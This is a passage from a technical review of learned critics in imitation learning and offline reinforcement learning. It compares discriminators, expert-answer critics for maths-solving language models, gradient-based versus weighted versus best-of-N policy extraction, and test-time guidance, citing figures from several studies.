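A discriminator learns any difference between the expert's samples and the policy's, whether or not it matters for the task. If the ten mug recordings were all made on one sunny morning, a discriminator with camera input could distinguish them by the light. Its score would then rise as the lighting became more like that in the recordings, regardless of what happened to the mug.

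Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, give a robot example with far more data. They wanted to improve a policy that controls a simulated arm using camera images and a written instruction. The arm has to place an object on a plate, and the policy initially succeeded 26.2% of the time. Their expert was another policy that succeeded 93.8% of the time, and they recorded 1,280 of its runs.

The first discriminator received states and actions, and within a few training steps its accuracy was about 99.8%. The policy's success rate was 25.4%. Weaker training kept the discriminator's accuracy between 70% and 80%, which avoided saturation, but the policy's success rate stayed at about 26%. A third version received only the arm's eight joint positions and used several other stabilising measures. Its accuracy was about 78%, and the policy's success rate was 26.2%.

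Zhu and Wang then raised the policy's learning rate and kept the same discriminator recipe. Success reached 68.8%, and later 76.6% with more updates on each batch of practice runs. These runs also differed in other settings, so they do not isolate the effect of the learning rate, but they suggest that the discriminator's signal had already been usable and that the policy's updates had been too small to benefit from it. The discriminator's accuracy and the policy's early lack of progress were both poor tests of the critic. A temporary improvement is also a poor test, because success during practice peaked at 42% in one control run that used random noise as the reward.

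The discriminator behind the best result had no information about the object or the plate, so an arm that made the expert's movements with an empty gripper could get a high score. In this case, the slope towards the expert's joint positions also led largely towards success, probably because the policy could already see the object and sometimes grasp it. A policy without those abilities might learn only to imitate the expert's movements.

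### Critics learned from expert answers

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can check whether an answer to a maths problem is correct. But software can only replace a word with another, not shift it by 0.01, so text has no continuous action gradient and the critic acts only through rewards or rankings. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) uses the critic's score as a reward and does not differentiate through the generated text.

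In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) measured how far expert-likeness differs from correctness. They trained critics on human-written solutions to school maths problems and on a language model's own attempts. For the simplest critic, every human solution was a positive example and every attempt a negative one. A second version also counted an attempt as positive if its final answer matched the human one. A third added human solutions with deliberate errors, such as swapped arithmetic signs, as negative examples. These keep the expert's style, so style no longer identifies the positive examples.

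The table shows results for a model with 3 billion parameters. The last column is the chance, in percent, that a random correct solution outscores a random incorrect one, so guessing would give 50.

| Critic's training examples | Accuracy of the trained policy (%) | Gain from picking the top-scoring solution (points) | Correct solution scores higher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert against policy | 31 | 4 | 62 |
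| With matching answers as positives | 56 | 8 | 77 |
| With sign errors as negatives too | 56 | 18 | 85 |

The correlation between the critic's score and correctness rose from 0.18 for the simplest critic to 0.47 with matching answers and 0.54 with the full set of deliberate errors. Separating the expert from the policy gave only a weak signal of success. Most of the improvement in the trained policy came from comparing final answers, which is close to labeling the attempts as successes or failures. To get the same benefit, a robot would need a way to detect that the mug is on the hook.

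*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) still trains the critic to tell the expert from the policy, but shows it both answers to the same question. The method, RARO, uses one language model in both roles. As the critic, the model reasons in writing, then picks the answer it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. On the maths tasks, it earns 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie gives a higher expected reward when the critic is less than 55% confident in its choice. As the policy, the model earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie.

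The table gives accuracy on two kinds of maths problem and the share of poems that a separate language model preferred to the expert's. Cloning here means fine-tuning on the expert's answers. In the last column, a program that checks the answer replaces the critic.

| Task | Expert answers in the dataset | Cloning | RARO | Training with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach 24 from four numbers | 131,000 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
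| General mathematics | 103,000 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry | 40,000 | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

These critics were trained on tens of thousands of demonstrations, so the results are weak evidence about learning from ten. The maths tasks also give a critic little opportunity to reward style. In the general mathematics task, Cai and colleagues discarded the dataset's worked solutions and kept only the final answers, so an answer that matches the expert's is usually correct. On poetry, where style is part of the task, the rewards of both the critic and the policy oscillated during training.

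### Remembering old mistakes

A critic that trains only against the latest policy can forget how to recognise earlier mistakes. Cai and colleagues found that the policy could then cycle through strategies that had worked against the critic before, so they take half of the critic's examples from a store of all past answers. Without the store, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on general mathematics fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, and training eventually collapsed.

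Ma and colleagues studied the choice of negative examples in isolation. They built on the method of *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), in which a critic learns to score a stronger model's response above the student model's response to the same prompt. They proved that the ideal score is again the logarithm of a response's probability under the expert divided by its probability under the distribution of negative examples, up to a constant for each prompt. Changing the negative examples therefore changes what the critic rewards.

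In the example with two grips, the ideal scores of the handle and the rim differ by log 16, or 2.77. If half the negative examples come from earlier policies that chose each grip equally often, the difference shrinks to 2.01. The grips still rank the same, but their scores depend less on the latest policy's choices. With 192,014 responses from the stronger model, replacing half of each batch with recent past comparisons improved the student's results by 1 to 2 percentage points on average, with the same amount of critic training.

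### Ranking answers from another model

Cai and colleagues also used their trained critic to choose among finished answers in a knockout tournament. Every training pair had contained one expert answer, but in the tournament both answers came from the policy. With 16 candidates per problem, the critic still raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on general mathematics from 57.8% to 68.4%.

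Fanconi and colleagues came closer to testing a critic on a different policy. They used critics trained alongside two language models to rank 16 solutions from a third, which they had fine-tuned separately on expert solutions. Each critic had trained on one of three datasets, and they tested it on all three. Picking the top-scoring solution beat a random pick in all 18 combinations, by up to 13 points.

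When many samples are available, simply taking the most common final answer can work better than using a critic. On the school maths problems, with 16 solutions per problem, this majority vote improved the policy's accuracy by 15.6 points, while critics built from the same base model as the policy improved it by 8 to 11 points. With only two solutions per problem, the majority vote gained 0.3 points and the critics gained 5 to 6.

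## Gradient, weighted imitation or selection: a controlled comparison

In adversarial imitation the critic changes whenever the policy does, so a poor result could come from the critic or from the way the policy learns from it. Park and colleagues separated the two in their study of whether value learning is the main bottleneck in offline reinforcement learning. They trained critics without any input from a policy, then used the same critic in three ways. How the critic was used often mattered more than how it was trained, and following its gradient usually worked best. However, most of their data came from noisy or exploratory behaviour.

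### Three policies from one critic

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is the weighted cloning described earlier. It chooses the policy π that maximises

average over recorded (s, a) of exp( α · (Q(s, a) − V(s)) ) · log π(a | s)

At α = 0, every recorded action has the same weight, so this is plain cloning. A larger α puts more of the weight on actions with a high advantage.

DDPG+BC combines the actor's update from DDPG with behaviour cloning. It maximises

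average over recorded (s, a) of Q(s, μ(s)) + α · log π(a | s)

where μ(s) is the policy's mean action. Here α has the opposite effect: a large α gives cloning and α = 0 removes the cloning penalty.

The third method, SfBC, is best-of-N selection from a cloned policy, with N = 1, 16 or 64.

Suppose the data contain two equally common actions in some state, 0.2 and 0.4, and a linear critic scores them 1.0 and 1.5. For a bell-curve policy of fixed width, AWR's mean action is a weighted average of the two, so it can't exceed 0.4. It is 0.35 for α = 2 and just under 0.4 for α = 10. With a policy width of 1, as in the study, DDPG+BC's mean action is 0.3 + 2.5/α, which gives 0.55 for α = 10 and reaches the robot's limit of 1 for α = 1. If the cloned policy for SfBC has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 16 samples averages about 0.48 and the best of 64 about 0.53. Whether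 0.55 is better than 0.4 depends on whether the true value keeps rising beyond the recorded actions.

### Reading one matrix

More data can improve the critic, the policy or both. To separate these effects, Park and colleagues trained the critic on one amount of data and the policy on another, and arranged the scores in a grid. The smaller datasets are subsets of the larger ones. The experiment took 15,488 runs in total, covering eight simulated tasks with two kinds of critic per task and eight random seeds per cell.

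One kind of critic was IQL, and the other was usually SARSA, which uses the next recorded action in its training target. In tasks where the robot has to reach a specified goal, contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) replaced SARSA. CRL trains a classifier to distinguish goals that a run later reached from randomly drawn ones.

The grid below is for exorl-cheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to run. The data are ten million steps from agents that explored without pursuing this task, so the actions are varied and many are poor. The critic is trained with SARSA. Each cell gives the scores of AWR, DDPG+BC and SfBC, in that order.

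| Steps of policy data | Critic: 0.1 million | Critic: 0.3 million | Critic: 1 million | Critic: 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 million | 38 / 75 / 38 | 43 / 53 / 39 | 51 / 91 / 44 | 57 / 157 / 62 |
| 0.3 million | 58 / 90 / 51 | 54 / 102 / 58 | 69 / 123 / 74 | 77 / 180 / 118 |
| 1 million | 72 / 94 / 72 | 74 / 127 / 80 | 86 / 152 / 109 | 108 / 224 / 187 |
| 10 million | 91 / 98 / 76 | 103 / 127 / 82 | 119 / 159 / 114 | 153 / 250 / 216 |

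Along the bottom row, only the critic improves. AWR benefits least from this, gaining 62 points, compared with 140 for SfBC and 152 for DDPG+BC. The top right cell combines an excellent critic with a policy trained on little data. DDPG+BC scores 157 there, slightly more than AWR scores with ten million steps for both critic and policy. SfBC scores only 62, because a good ranking can't help much when the cloned policy proposes few good actions. Its score rises to 216 as the policy data grow.

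Averaged over the whole grid, DDPG+BC scored 131, SfBC 89 and AWR 78.

### Where each method won

Park and colleagues count DDPG+BC as better than AWR or as good in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and critic. It had the higher average in 13 of those. The other two were a hopping robot task, where it trailed by one point, and a maze task with a SARSA critic, where all three methods scored 0. The exception was gc-roboverse with an IQL critic, where AWR scored 23 and DDPG+BC scored 20. In that task, an arm rearranges objects to match a target image.

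Selection had the highest average in one combination, antmaze-large with an IQL critic. In this task a four-legged robot has to cross a maze and earns reward only for arriving. SfBC averaged 24, DDPG+BC 17 and AWR 12. Almost all of SfBC's lead over DDPG+BC came from critics trained on 0.3 million steps. With such a critic and one million steps of policy data, SfBC had a success rate of 48%, AWR 27% and DDPG+BC 7%. When the critic also had a million steps, SfBC reached 45% and DDPG+BC 43%. So the critic trained on less data could rank the cloned policy's proposals usefully, even though its gradient was a poor guide for training.

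More candidates did not always help. Raising N from 16 to 64 lowered SfBC's success on this maze from 45% to 15%, with a million steps in both cases.

On gc-antmaze-large, a version of the maze with varying goals, the better method depended on how much data the policy was trained on. With IQL, both methods averaged 58. With 0.1 million steps of policy data, DDPG+BC scored 48 to 58 and SfBC scored 30 to 46. With 10 million steps, DDPG+BC scored 56 to 62 and SfBC scored 67 to 74.

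Later work has also found cases where selection works better. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, raised average success over 30 simulated tasks from 47.89% to 68.49% by using an IQL critic to rank a cloned policy's actions rather than to train the policy.

### Why the gradient uses more of the critic

Park and colleagues give three reasons for AWR's weaker results. One is the limit shown in the example with actions 0.2 and 0.4. AWR's actions stay within the convex hull of the recorded actions (the set of their weighted averages), whereas DDPG+BC can follow the critic's gradient outside it. On an exploratory dataset for a walking robot, DDPG+BC's actions spread widely, while AWR's clustered around the centre of the range.

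AWR also effectively learns from fewer examples than the dataset contains, because a few heavily weighted ones can dominate training. An example with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e². On the maze with varying goals and 0.1 million steps, AWR with α = 3 overfitted severely, with its loss falling on the training data but not on held-out data. DDPG+BC uses the critic at every recorded state and weights those states equally.

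The last reason is that AWR's weights are exponentials and therefore always positive, so it raises the probability of every recorded action, including bad ones. In theory this doesn't matter if the data cover all possible actions, because probabilities must sum to one and the better actions take probability away from the bad ones. But when each state occurs only once, a flexible policy can memorise the action recorded for it. The weights then have no effect and the result is plain cloning.

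Ten demonstrations are an extreme case of this. In a state with a single recorded action, AWR can only train the policy to copy that action. DDPG+BC can still learn something else from the critic there, but only by moving to an unrecorded action, so its advantage depends on extrapolation. Some researchers prefer AWR because it avoids this. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026), for example, uses it to keep actions within the hull of the data and avoid querying the critic outside the data.

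### Critics with the least data

The critics with the least data in the study learned from 0.1 million steps, still 50 times as many as in ten demonstrations of 200 steps. The table gives scores when the critic and the policy both had this amount of data. The cloning column is AWR with α = 0.

| Task | Source of data | Critic | Cloning | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with varying goals | Noisy expert | IQL | 1 | 22 | 48 | 30 |
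| Kitchen tasks with an arm | Noisy, biased expert | IQL | 37 | 44 | 67 | 55 |
| Walking on two legs | Partly trained policy | IQL | 65 | 66 | 76 | 59 |
| Running (exorl-cheetah) | Exploring agents | SARSA | 34 | 38 | 75 | 38 |
| Running (exorl-cheetah) | Exploring agents | IQL | 31 | 35 | 21 | 32 |

The gradient led in four of these five rows, so a critic doesn't need millions of steps for its gradient to help. In the last row, the gradient did harm. Selection with the same critic was harmless, with the best of 16 candidates scoring 31 and a single random candidate 32. The SARSA critic learned from the same data, but its gradient more than doubled the score of cloning, so how a critic is trained can determine whether its gradient helps.

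These scores also depend on choosing the right α, and Park and colleagues reported the best setting for each cell. In the kitchen, DDPG+BC scored 67 with α = 100 but 26 with α = 30 and 3 with α = 10, far below cloning. In the maze it scored 48 with α = 1, about 20 with α three times larger or smaller, and 0 with α = 0.1. Reporting the best setting makes every method look better, but not equally. AWR with α = 0 and SfBC with N = 1 are both plain cloning, so tuning could switch the critic off for those methods, but no setting tried for DDPG+BC did so. In the last row of the table, the largest α tried for DDPG+BC was 1, and a stronger penalty might have prevented the harm.

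In some cases in the grids, the critic scored mostly unfamiliar data. In the kitchen, the policy had a million steps of data and an IQL critic had 0.1 million, so nine tenths of the policy's data was new to the critic. AWR did best with 97, against 88 for DDPG+BC and 66 for SfBC. With α = 30, DDPG+BC scored 5. AWR also used this critic to score unfamiliar steps, but they were all real behaviour from the same source, and a wrong score could only change how strongly the policy imitated them.

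### States met only at test time

Park and colleagues next asked what limits a policy once it has made good use of the critic. They measured the average squared difference between the policy's action and an expert's on three sets of states:

- recorded states used in training
- recorded states from the 5% of runs held out of training
- states the policy reached when it acted

Park and colleagues trained IQL agents on six simulated tasks, then let the agents practise and keep learning. In many of the tasks, practice reduced the error on states the policy reached but left it unchanged on both sets of recorded states. The error on the policy's own states was also the best predictor of performance. They conclude that current methods may already do about as well as they can on states like those in the data, and that the main difficulty is often generalising to new ones. In the mug task, this would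 mean the policy already acts well along the recorded path and fails after the gripper drifts off it.

As they acknowledge, the measure counts every action except the expert's as an error, even when several are equally good. If the expert always grips the mug by the handle, a successful grip on the rim counts as an error. The measurements also cover only the policy, so they do not show whether the critic's scores were any more accurate than the policy's actions in the unfamiliar states.

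A small experiment without a critic supports the view that generalisation matters. Park and colleagues trained cloned policies on the maze with varying goals, once with ordinary position coordinates and once with each coordinate converted into 32 smooth step functions. Both versions contain the same information, and the errors on recorded states were nearly identical. But the policies trained on converted coordinates performed much better, because they made smaller errors on the states they reached.

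### Correcting actions during the run

If the policy acts badly in new states, the critic might correct it there. Park and colleagues propose two ways to do this, both with a critic that no longer changes. On-the-fly policy extraction (OPEX) takes the policy's action a and shifts it once along the action gradient before the robot executes it:

a ← a + β · ∇ₐQ(s, a)

This needs one extra line of code and no further training. The other method, test-time training (TTT), changes the policy itself as the robot gathers experience. It maximises

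average of Q(s, μ(s)) − β · KL(π_old ‖ π)

over recorded states and the states the robot has met, where π_old is the policy before the run. The correction therefore accumulates over many runs, and the KL term limits how far the policy moves. In OPEX a larger β means a bigger correction, and in TTT a smaller one.

They compared OPEX and TTT with an ordinary IQL policy, trained by AWR, and with selection among 16 candidates. The eight tests covered hopping, walking, running, kitchen tasks and mazes. Both methods did better than both alternatives in many tests, often by a wide margin. This is direct evidence that a critic's gradient can improve another policy's finished actions. Zhou and colleagues and *QPILOTS* (2026) instead apply the gradient while a flow policy is still generating the action.

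The comparison doesn't establish that the improvement came from unfamiliar states. The starting policy was trained with AWR, which earlier experiments had shown makes poor use of the critic even with plenty of data, so a step along the gradient would probably have improved its actions in familiar states too. Starting from a DDPG+BC policy would have been a stricter test.

The right size of correction also varied widely. For OPEX, β was 0.0003 in the kitchen and 1 on the exploratory walking and running data. Some of the difference arises because the gradient depends on the scale of the rewards, but a team with a new robot would still have to find the right value. Neither method uses the outcome of a run to correct the critic. In the earlier example of two linear critics that fitted the same recordings, OPEX with β = 0.1 would move the expert's action from 0.5 to 0.7 with one critic and to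 0.3 with the other. TTT would keep training the policy toward actions its critic scored higher, until the KL term stopped it.

### Clean expert data

Park and colleagues advise practitioners to train critics on diverse data and to value coverage over quality, especially around the states a good policy would visit. To test this, they recorded expert policies with different amounts of random noise added to the actions, and trained IQL critics on the recordings. The table compares no noise with the strongest noise. The critic and the policy had the same amount of data.

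| Task | Steps | AWR, no noise | AWR, strongest noise | DDPG+BC, no noise | DDPG+BC, strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with varying goals | 0.1 million | 19 | 3 | 54 | 38 |
| Maze with varying goals | 10 million | 57 | 94 | 65 | 97 |
| Spinning a pen | 0.1 million | 115 | 121 | 119 | 123 |
| Spinning a pen | 1 million | 115 | 138 | 118 | 143 |

With large datasets, the noise helped a lot. Without it, a hundred times more data raised DDPG+BC's maze score only from 54 to 65, and ten times more made no real difference to pen spinning. But with 0.1 million steps, noise helped little or not at all on the pen task and lowered scores in the maze, although the drop for DDPG+BC is within the variation between random seeds. The results therefore favour coverage over quality only when the dataset is large enough to contain both the mistakes and plenty of good behaviour. They give no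 clear reason to add noise to the expert when only ten recordings can be made.

The score of 54 is the study's most encouraging result for learning from experts, since AWR reached only 19 on the same clean data. But even without noise, the maze data are more varied than ten mug recordings. The maze expert travels to many different goals, so the critic can compare the actions suited to one goal with those suited to another. The ten mug recordings all end at the same hook and lack this variety. Fujimoto and colleagues' expert data also lacked it, and a larger gradient correction made BCQ worse on those data.

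A small dataset also makes tuning harder. A team could start with a strong cloning penalty or a very small β, but it couldn't tell from the ten recordings which setting works, because the settings differ in how they treat actions outside the recordings. The team would have to test the settings on the robot. Those trials would show how the policy fails and which unfamiliar states it reaches, and the critic could learn from that too.

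## Using the critic only to rank the policy's own proposals

Best-of-N selection chooses among actions the policy proposed, so it can't produce an action that neither the expert nor the policy would ever take, as a gradient correction can. The critic only has to rank a few plausible candidates roughly correctly, and its gradients don't have to be reliable.

Lin and colleagues argue that a critic should only rank the policy's own proposals whenever the data are fixed. If the policy can't try actions and see the results, nothing corrects the critic when it overrates an action, so a policy trained on the critic's scores can drift towards that action.

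### A frozen policy and a separate critic

In this method, a flow policy learns by plain behavior cloning and then stays frozen, while a critic trains separately on the same data. To act, the robot samples N actions from the policy and executes the one the critic scores highest. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly calibrated critic can still select well.

N also limits how far the robot can depart from the cloned policy. The robot can only execute actions the policy proposes, so its chance of executing a certain kind of action is at most N times the policy's own probability of proposing it. If 0.5% of the policy's proposals would drop the mug, a robot choosing among N = 4 proposals drops it in at most 2% of decisions, however wrong the critic is.

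### How far a trained policy drifts

To measure the drift, Lin and colleagues trained three diffusion policies from the same starting weights on a task where a four-legged robot moves a ball. One only cloned the data, one also used advantage weighting, and one also maximised Q. They projected the policies' actions onto a plane and marked the region that should contain 95% of the cloned policy's actions. The share of actions outside this region was 6.8% for cloning, 31.3% for advantage weighting and 16.8% for Q maximisation. These outside actions also tended to have higher critic scores, which suggests that training with the critic had moved the policies there.

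These figures don't show that the actions were bad, or even absent from the data. Advantage weighting drifted furthest, although its loss only imitates recorded actions. Some of that drift may be towards good actions that are rare in the dataset, which the weighting is meant to favour. Lin and colleagues caution that their region is not a formal test of whether an action is off-support.

Lin and colleagues then varied the strength of CQL's penalty on unrecorded actions, in a task where an arm moves two cubes. The share of actions outside the region was smallest at a strength of 2, but success was highest at 10. Stronger penalties than that lowered success without bringing the actions closer to the cloned policy's. They suspect that such penalties compress all the critic's scores, so it no longer separates good actions from bad ones.

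The difference between the two best settings is unsurprising, since the cloned policy succeeds only about 6% of the time on this task. Every new penalty strength requires retraining, but engineers can change N, the similar setting for selection, without retraining.

### Results on thirty tasks

The main experiment covered 30 simulated goal-reaching tasks for a robot, five in each of six environments. The critics learned from standard benchmark datasets of navigation and undirected play, which are far larger and more varied than ten demonstrations. The table gives success rates in percent. The second column of results is for a policy trained with the IQL critic, and the last two are for methods where a critic only ranks the cloned policy's proposals.

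| Environment | Cloning | IQL trains the policy | IQL ranks | Q-learning ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, four-legged robot | 25 | 31 | 34 | 41 |
| Maze, humanoid | 7 | 19 | 50 | 33 |
| Moving a ball | 15 | 78 | 93 | 89 |
| Moving two cubes | 6 | 67 | 79 | 61 |
| Drawer, window and other objects | 31 | 64 | 71 | 58 |
| Button puzzle | 1 | 28 | 84 | 87 |

With the IQL critic ranking proposals, average success rose from 47.89% to 68.49%. The plain Q-learning critic, which has no special protection against overrating unrecorded actions, averaged about 61% in the same role, worse than the IQL critic but better than the policy that IQL trained. Lin and colleagues explain that cloned proposals mostly stay near the data, so the critic rarely scores the actions it is most likely to overrate.

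On the button puzzle, the Q-learning critic reached 87% and the IQL-trained policy 28%. Most of that gap must come from the switch to ranking, because the IQL critic reached 84% when it ranked proposals, though they attribute the gap to IQL's conservative value estimates.

Lin and colleagues gave selection with the IQL critic an advantage by choosing the best N for each task from six values, using the same evaluation scores that they report. On four tasks the best N was 1, so the critic had no effect. On one of these tasks, the same cloned policy has a success rate of 11% in the selection column and 24% in the cloning column, so single-task scores are evidently noisy.

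In two mazes, every version of selection also did worse than a policy trained with a contrastive critic, which learns to recognise the goals that a run later reaches. That policy scored 88% in the four-legged robot's maze and 69% in the humanoid's, but in the other four environments it did much worse than selection with IQL.

### Two forerunners

Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023), in *IDQL*, had already combined an IQL critic with a cloned diffusion policy. The policy proposed 32 to 128 actions, and the robot executed the one the critic scored highest. Over 15 standard simulated datasets, this selection raised IQL's total score from 1,070 to 1,214, on a scale where an expert earns about 100 per dataset. Diffusion Q-learning, which trains a diffusion policy with the critic's gradient, reached 1,210 when its developers could tune it freely. When every method had only one adjustable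 setting for each group of tasks, diffusion Q-learning fell to 957 and IDQL to 1,151. For a team that can't run many trials on its robot, how well a method works with little tuning may matter more than its best score.

In *Steering Your Generalists*, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) applied selection to real robots with a method called V-GPS. They trained one critic on about 175,000 demonstrations of varying quality and used it to rank the proposals of five existing policies, without changing the policies. The critic takes camera images and a written instruction as input, and its reward marks the last three steps of each demonstration as success. Its training method, Cal-QL, resembles CQL but stops lowering scores once they fall to the value of a reference policy.

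On six tasks with a real arm, V-GPS raised one policy's average success from 24% to 44%. That policy often released a toy mushroom before reaching the target cloth, and the critic ranked actions that kept the gripper closed higher until the arm was in place. In simulation, average success rose for all five policies, by 1 to 16 percentage points, though it fell on some tasks.

This is good evidence that a critic trained on demonstrations can evaluate policies trained on other data. But this critic's training data covered two types of robot performing hundreds of tasks, far more variety than ten recordings of one task provide. Even so, Nakamoto and colleagues expect it to help little with completely unfamiliar objects or instructions.

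### More candidates, more chances to be wrong

If the critic ranked proposals perfectly, a larger N could only help. Lin and colleagues measured the effect of N with a real IQL critic. The table gives success rates in percent.

| N | Puzzle, cloned policy | Puzzle, IQL-trained policy | Two cubes, cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 32.0 | 63.6 | 69.3 |
| 4 | 64.4 | 71.6 | 77.1 |
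| 8 | 75.6 | 64.9 | 69.3 |
| 16 | 78.2 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| 32 | 76.4 | 66.2 | 62.4 |

Using the critic to choose the better of two proposals at every step raised success on the cube task from 5% to 69%. The critic's ranking produced this gain, since picking at random from 32 proposals gave only 7%. Most of the benefit came from the first few proposals, and success eventually declined as more were added.

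The puzzle results are much stronger evidence for ranking than for freezing the policy. Ranking raised the success rate of the IQL-trained policy by up to 40 percentage points and that of the cloned policy, which started from zero, by up to 78. But their best scores, 71.6% and 78.2%, differ by less than the variation between random seeds.

A small example shows why success can fall as N grows. Suppose the mug arm is about to make its last movement. Of the policy's proposals, 20% succeed 90% of the time and 79.5% succeed half the time, and the critic correctly scores them 0.9 and 0.5. The remaining 0.5% always drop the mug, but the critic scores them 0.95. The robot therefore drops the mug whenever at least one of its N candidates is one of these. The probability of that is 1 − 0.995^N.

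| N | Chance of drawing a dropping action | Average score of the chosen action | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.58 | 58% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 0.74 | 72% |
| 16 | 7.7% | 0.89 | 82% |
| 64 | 27.4% | 0.91 | 65% |
| 256 | 72.3% | 0.94 | 25% |

The overrated action almost never appears at N = 4 but usually does at N = 256. The critic's scores cannot be used to detect the problem, because they keep rising with N after success has started to fall. Even with a small N, the robot is not safe over a long run. If each of 50 steps had the same flaw, a robot with N = 4 would draw a dropping action at least once in 63% of its runs.

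The same formula applies to rare actions that really are excellent. If 0.5% of the policy's proposals were uniquely good, at least one would be sampled in 2% of decisions with N = 4 and in 72% with N = 256. Raising N to find them also makes overrated actions more likely to appear.

### Critics that fail as rankers

Singh (2026), in *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, tested this use of a critic on a problem with known values. Each action moves a point, and its value is the negative of the point's remaining distance to a goal. The recorded actions and the best action lay inside a disc, but 71% of the candidates lay outside it. With 256 candidates, a random choice had a value 0.57 below that of the best candidate. The gap was 0.98 for a standard contrastive critic and only 0.08 for a critic trained with a temporal-difference loss. As the number of candidates grew, the contrastive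 critic chose actions with higher scores but lower true values.

A large N is therefore not always harmful, even when most candidates are off-support. Across eight robot benchmarks, the contrastive critics almost perfectly distinguished goals that a run would reach from unrelated ones, which is the task they were trained on. Ranking several actions for the same goal is a different task, and Singh recommends testing it directly before deployment. A critic that ranks actions poorly may still provide a useful gradient. The policy that did so well in the mazes of Lin and colleagues was also trained with a contrastive critic, though the two studies used different networks and tests.

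*Adjoint Guidance Flow* (Kim, Jun and colleagues, 2026) reports the most severe failure. The paper used critics trained on recorded runs of MolmoAct2, a robot policy with 5.5 billion parameters, to rank that policy's proposals. On one group of simulated tasks, the policy alone succeeded 75.4% of the time. Success fell to 10.4% when the critic chose among 4 proposals, 2.0% among 8 and 0.6% among 16. Meanwhile, the gap between the critic's score for the chosen action and its average score for the candidates rose from 0.22 to 0.45. The other three groups of tasks showed the same pattern. In two smaller or different setups, selection roughly matched the original policy or improved on it slightly.

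Kim and colleagues checked that they had used the right critic and had not reversed the ranking by mistake. They conclude that the ranking had picked out rare proposals whose values the critic overestimated. But rare fatal actions alone can't explain why success fell from 75.4% of runs with one proposal per decision to 10.4% with four. At most 24.6% of the one-proposal runs contained a fatal proposal, so with four independent proposals per decision, at least 0.754⁴, or 32%, of runs should still contain none. The ranking must also have favored actions that are tolerable once but not repeatedly, such as a slight pull in the same wrong direction at every step. Using the same critics' gradients to make small corrections to the policy's actions did no such damage.

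### Keeping a large N safe

One remedy is to rank candidates by more than the critic's average score. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, use several critics and a separate model μ of how likely each action is in the dataset. Their ranking score is

mean of the critics' scores − λ · their standard deviation + w · z(log μ(a | s))

where z measures how many standard deviations a candidate's log-probability lies above or below the average of the current candidates. The term with λ penalises disagreement between critics, and the term with w penalises unusual actions. In the mug example, suppose a dropping action lies two standard deviations below the average. With w = 0.4 it loses 0.8, far more than its false lead of 0.05.

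On standard simulated datasets, performance on walking and simple maze tasks kept improving up to about N = 1,024. When Wang and colleagues removed the term for unusual actions, the robot chose poorly supported actions more often. Removing the penalty for disagreement could lower performance even when the robot didn't choose such actions more often. But the model μ can't distinguish a rare mistake from a rare good action, so, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, their rule may reject the best action when it is uncommon. With ten demonstrations, μ's estimate of which actions are normal would also rest on very few examples.

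Earlier work had found that the policy's design also matters. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues noticed that a simple diffusion network produced many outliers, which a critic may wrongly score highly, and that raising N lowered performance. With a larger, better regularised network that produced fewer outliers, raising N improved performance on the walking tasks and made little difference in the mazes.

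### Cost and coverage

Computation grows with the number of candidates because the policy has to generate each one and the critic has to score it. With the small networks used by Lin and colleagues, going from 1 to 32 candidates took about 40 times as many arithmetic operations, but the time per decision rose only from 0.33 to 0.44 milliseconds because a graphics processor handled the candidates in parallel. Wang and colleagues also found almost no added delay with up to 2,048 candidates, though memory use roughly quadrupled. A policy with billions of parameters leaves the processor less spare capacity to handle candidates in parallel.

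Even with unlimited computing power, the critic can't select an action better than the best one the policy proposes. Lin and colleagues call this dependence on the policy's coverage the main limitation of their method. If the gripper has drifted two centimetres to the left and every proposal continues straight ahead, ranking the proposals can't correct the drift. A policy cloned from ten nearly identical demonstrations is likely to have this problem, because its proposals will be nearly identical too. A policy trained on more varied data could propose the missing correction, but the critic would have to recognise it without having seen one.

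## Steering a flow policy with the critic's gradient while it samples

Ranking the policy's proposals cannot correct a drifting gripper if none of them contains the correction. Guidance adds the critic's gradient to each sampling step, so it can produce a command the policy did not propose. Zhou and colleagues' Q-Guided Flow (QGF) applies guidance to a cloned flow policy.

The critics in the main experiments learned from 100 million transitions with recorded rewards, far more data than a few demonstrations provide, so these experiments mostly test how to use a well-trained critic. A later comparison used much smaller sets of near-expert demonstrations.

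### A correct critic with a misleading gradient

Sampling from the tilted target policy involves adding ∇ₐQ(s, a)/β to the policy's own direction, but this is exact only for finished actions. If aₜ is the action at sampling time t, then a₀ is pure noise and a₁ is the command the robot executes. The simplest choice is the naive gradient, which is the critic's gradient at aₜ. But the critic was trained only on finished actions, so aₜ is off-support. Early in sampling, aₜ may not even be a command the robot can carry out, and the critic's gradient there can point in any direction.

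The naive gradient can push an action towards the worse command even when the critic's values are all correct. Suppose the recordings contain two equally common commands in some state, 2 and 4, on a scale where the starting noise has a standard deviation of 1. The better command is 2, and the correct critic is Q(a) = −(a − 2)². At t = 0.5, an unfinished action is half noise and half command, so actions on their way to 2 cluster around 1 and actions on their way to 4 cluster around 2, with the dividing line at 1.5. An action at 1.4 would reach 2 without any guidance. But the naive gradient there is +1.2, because 2 lies above 1.4, and a strong enough push carries the action over the line towards 4.

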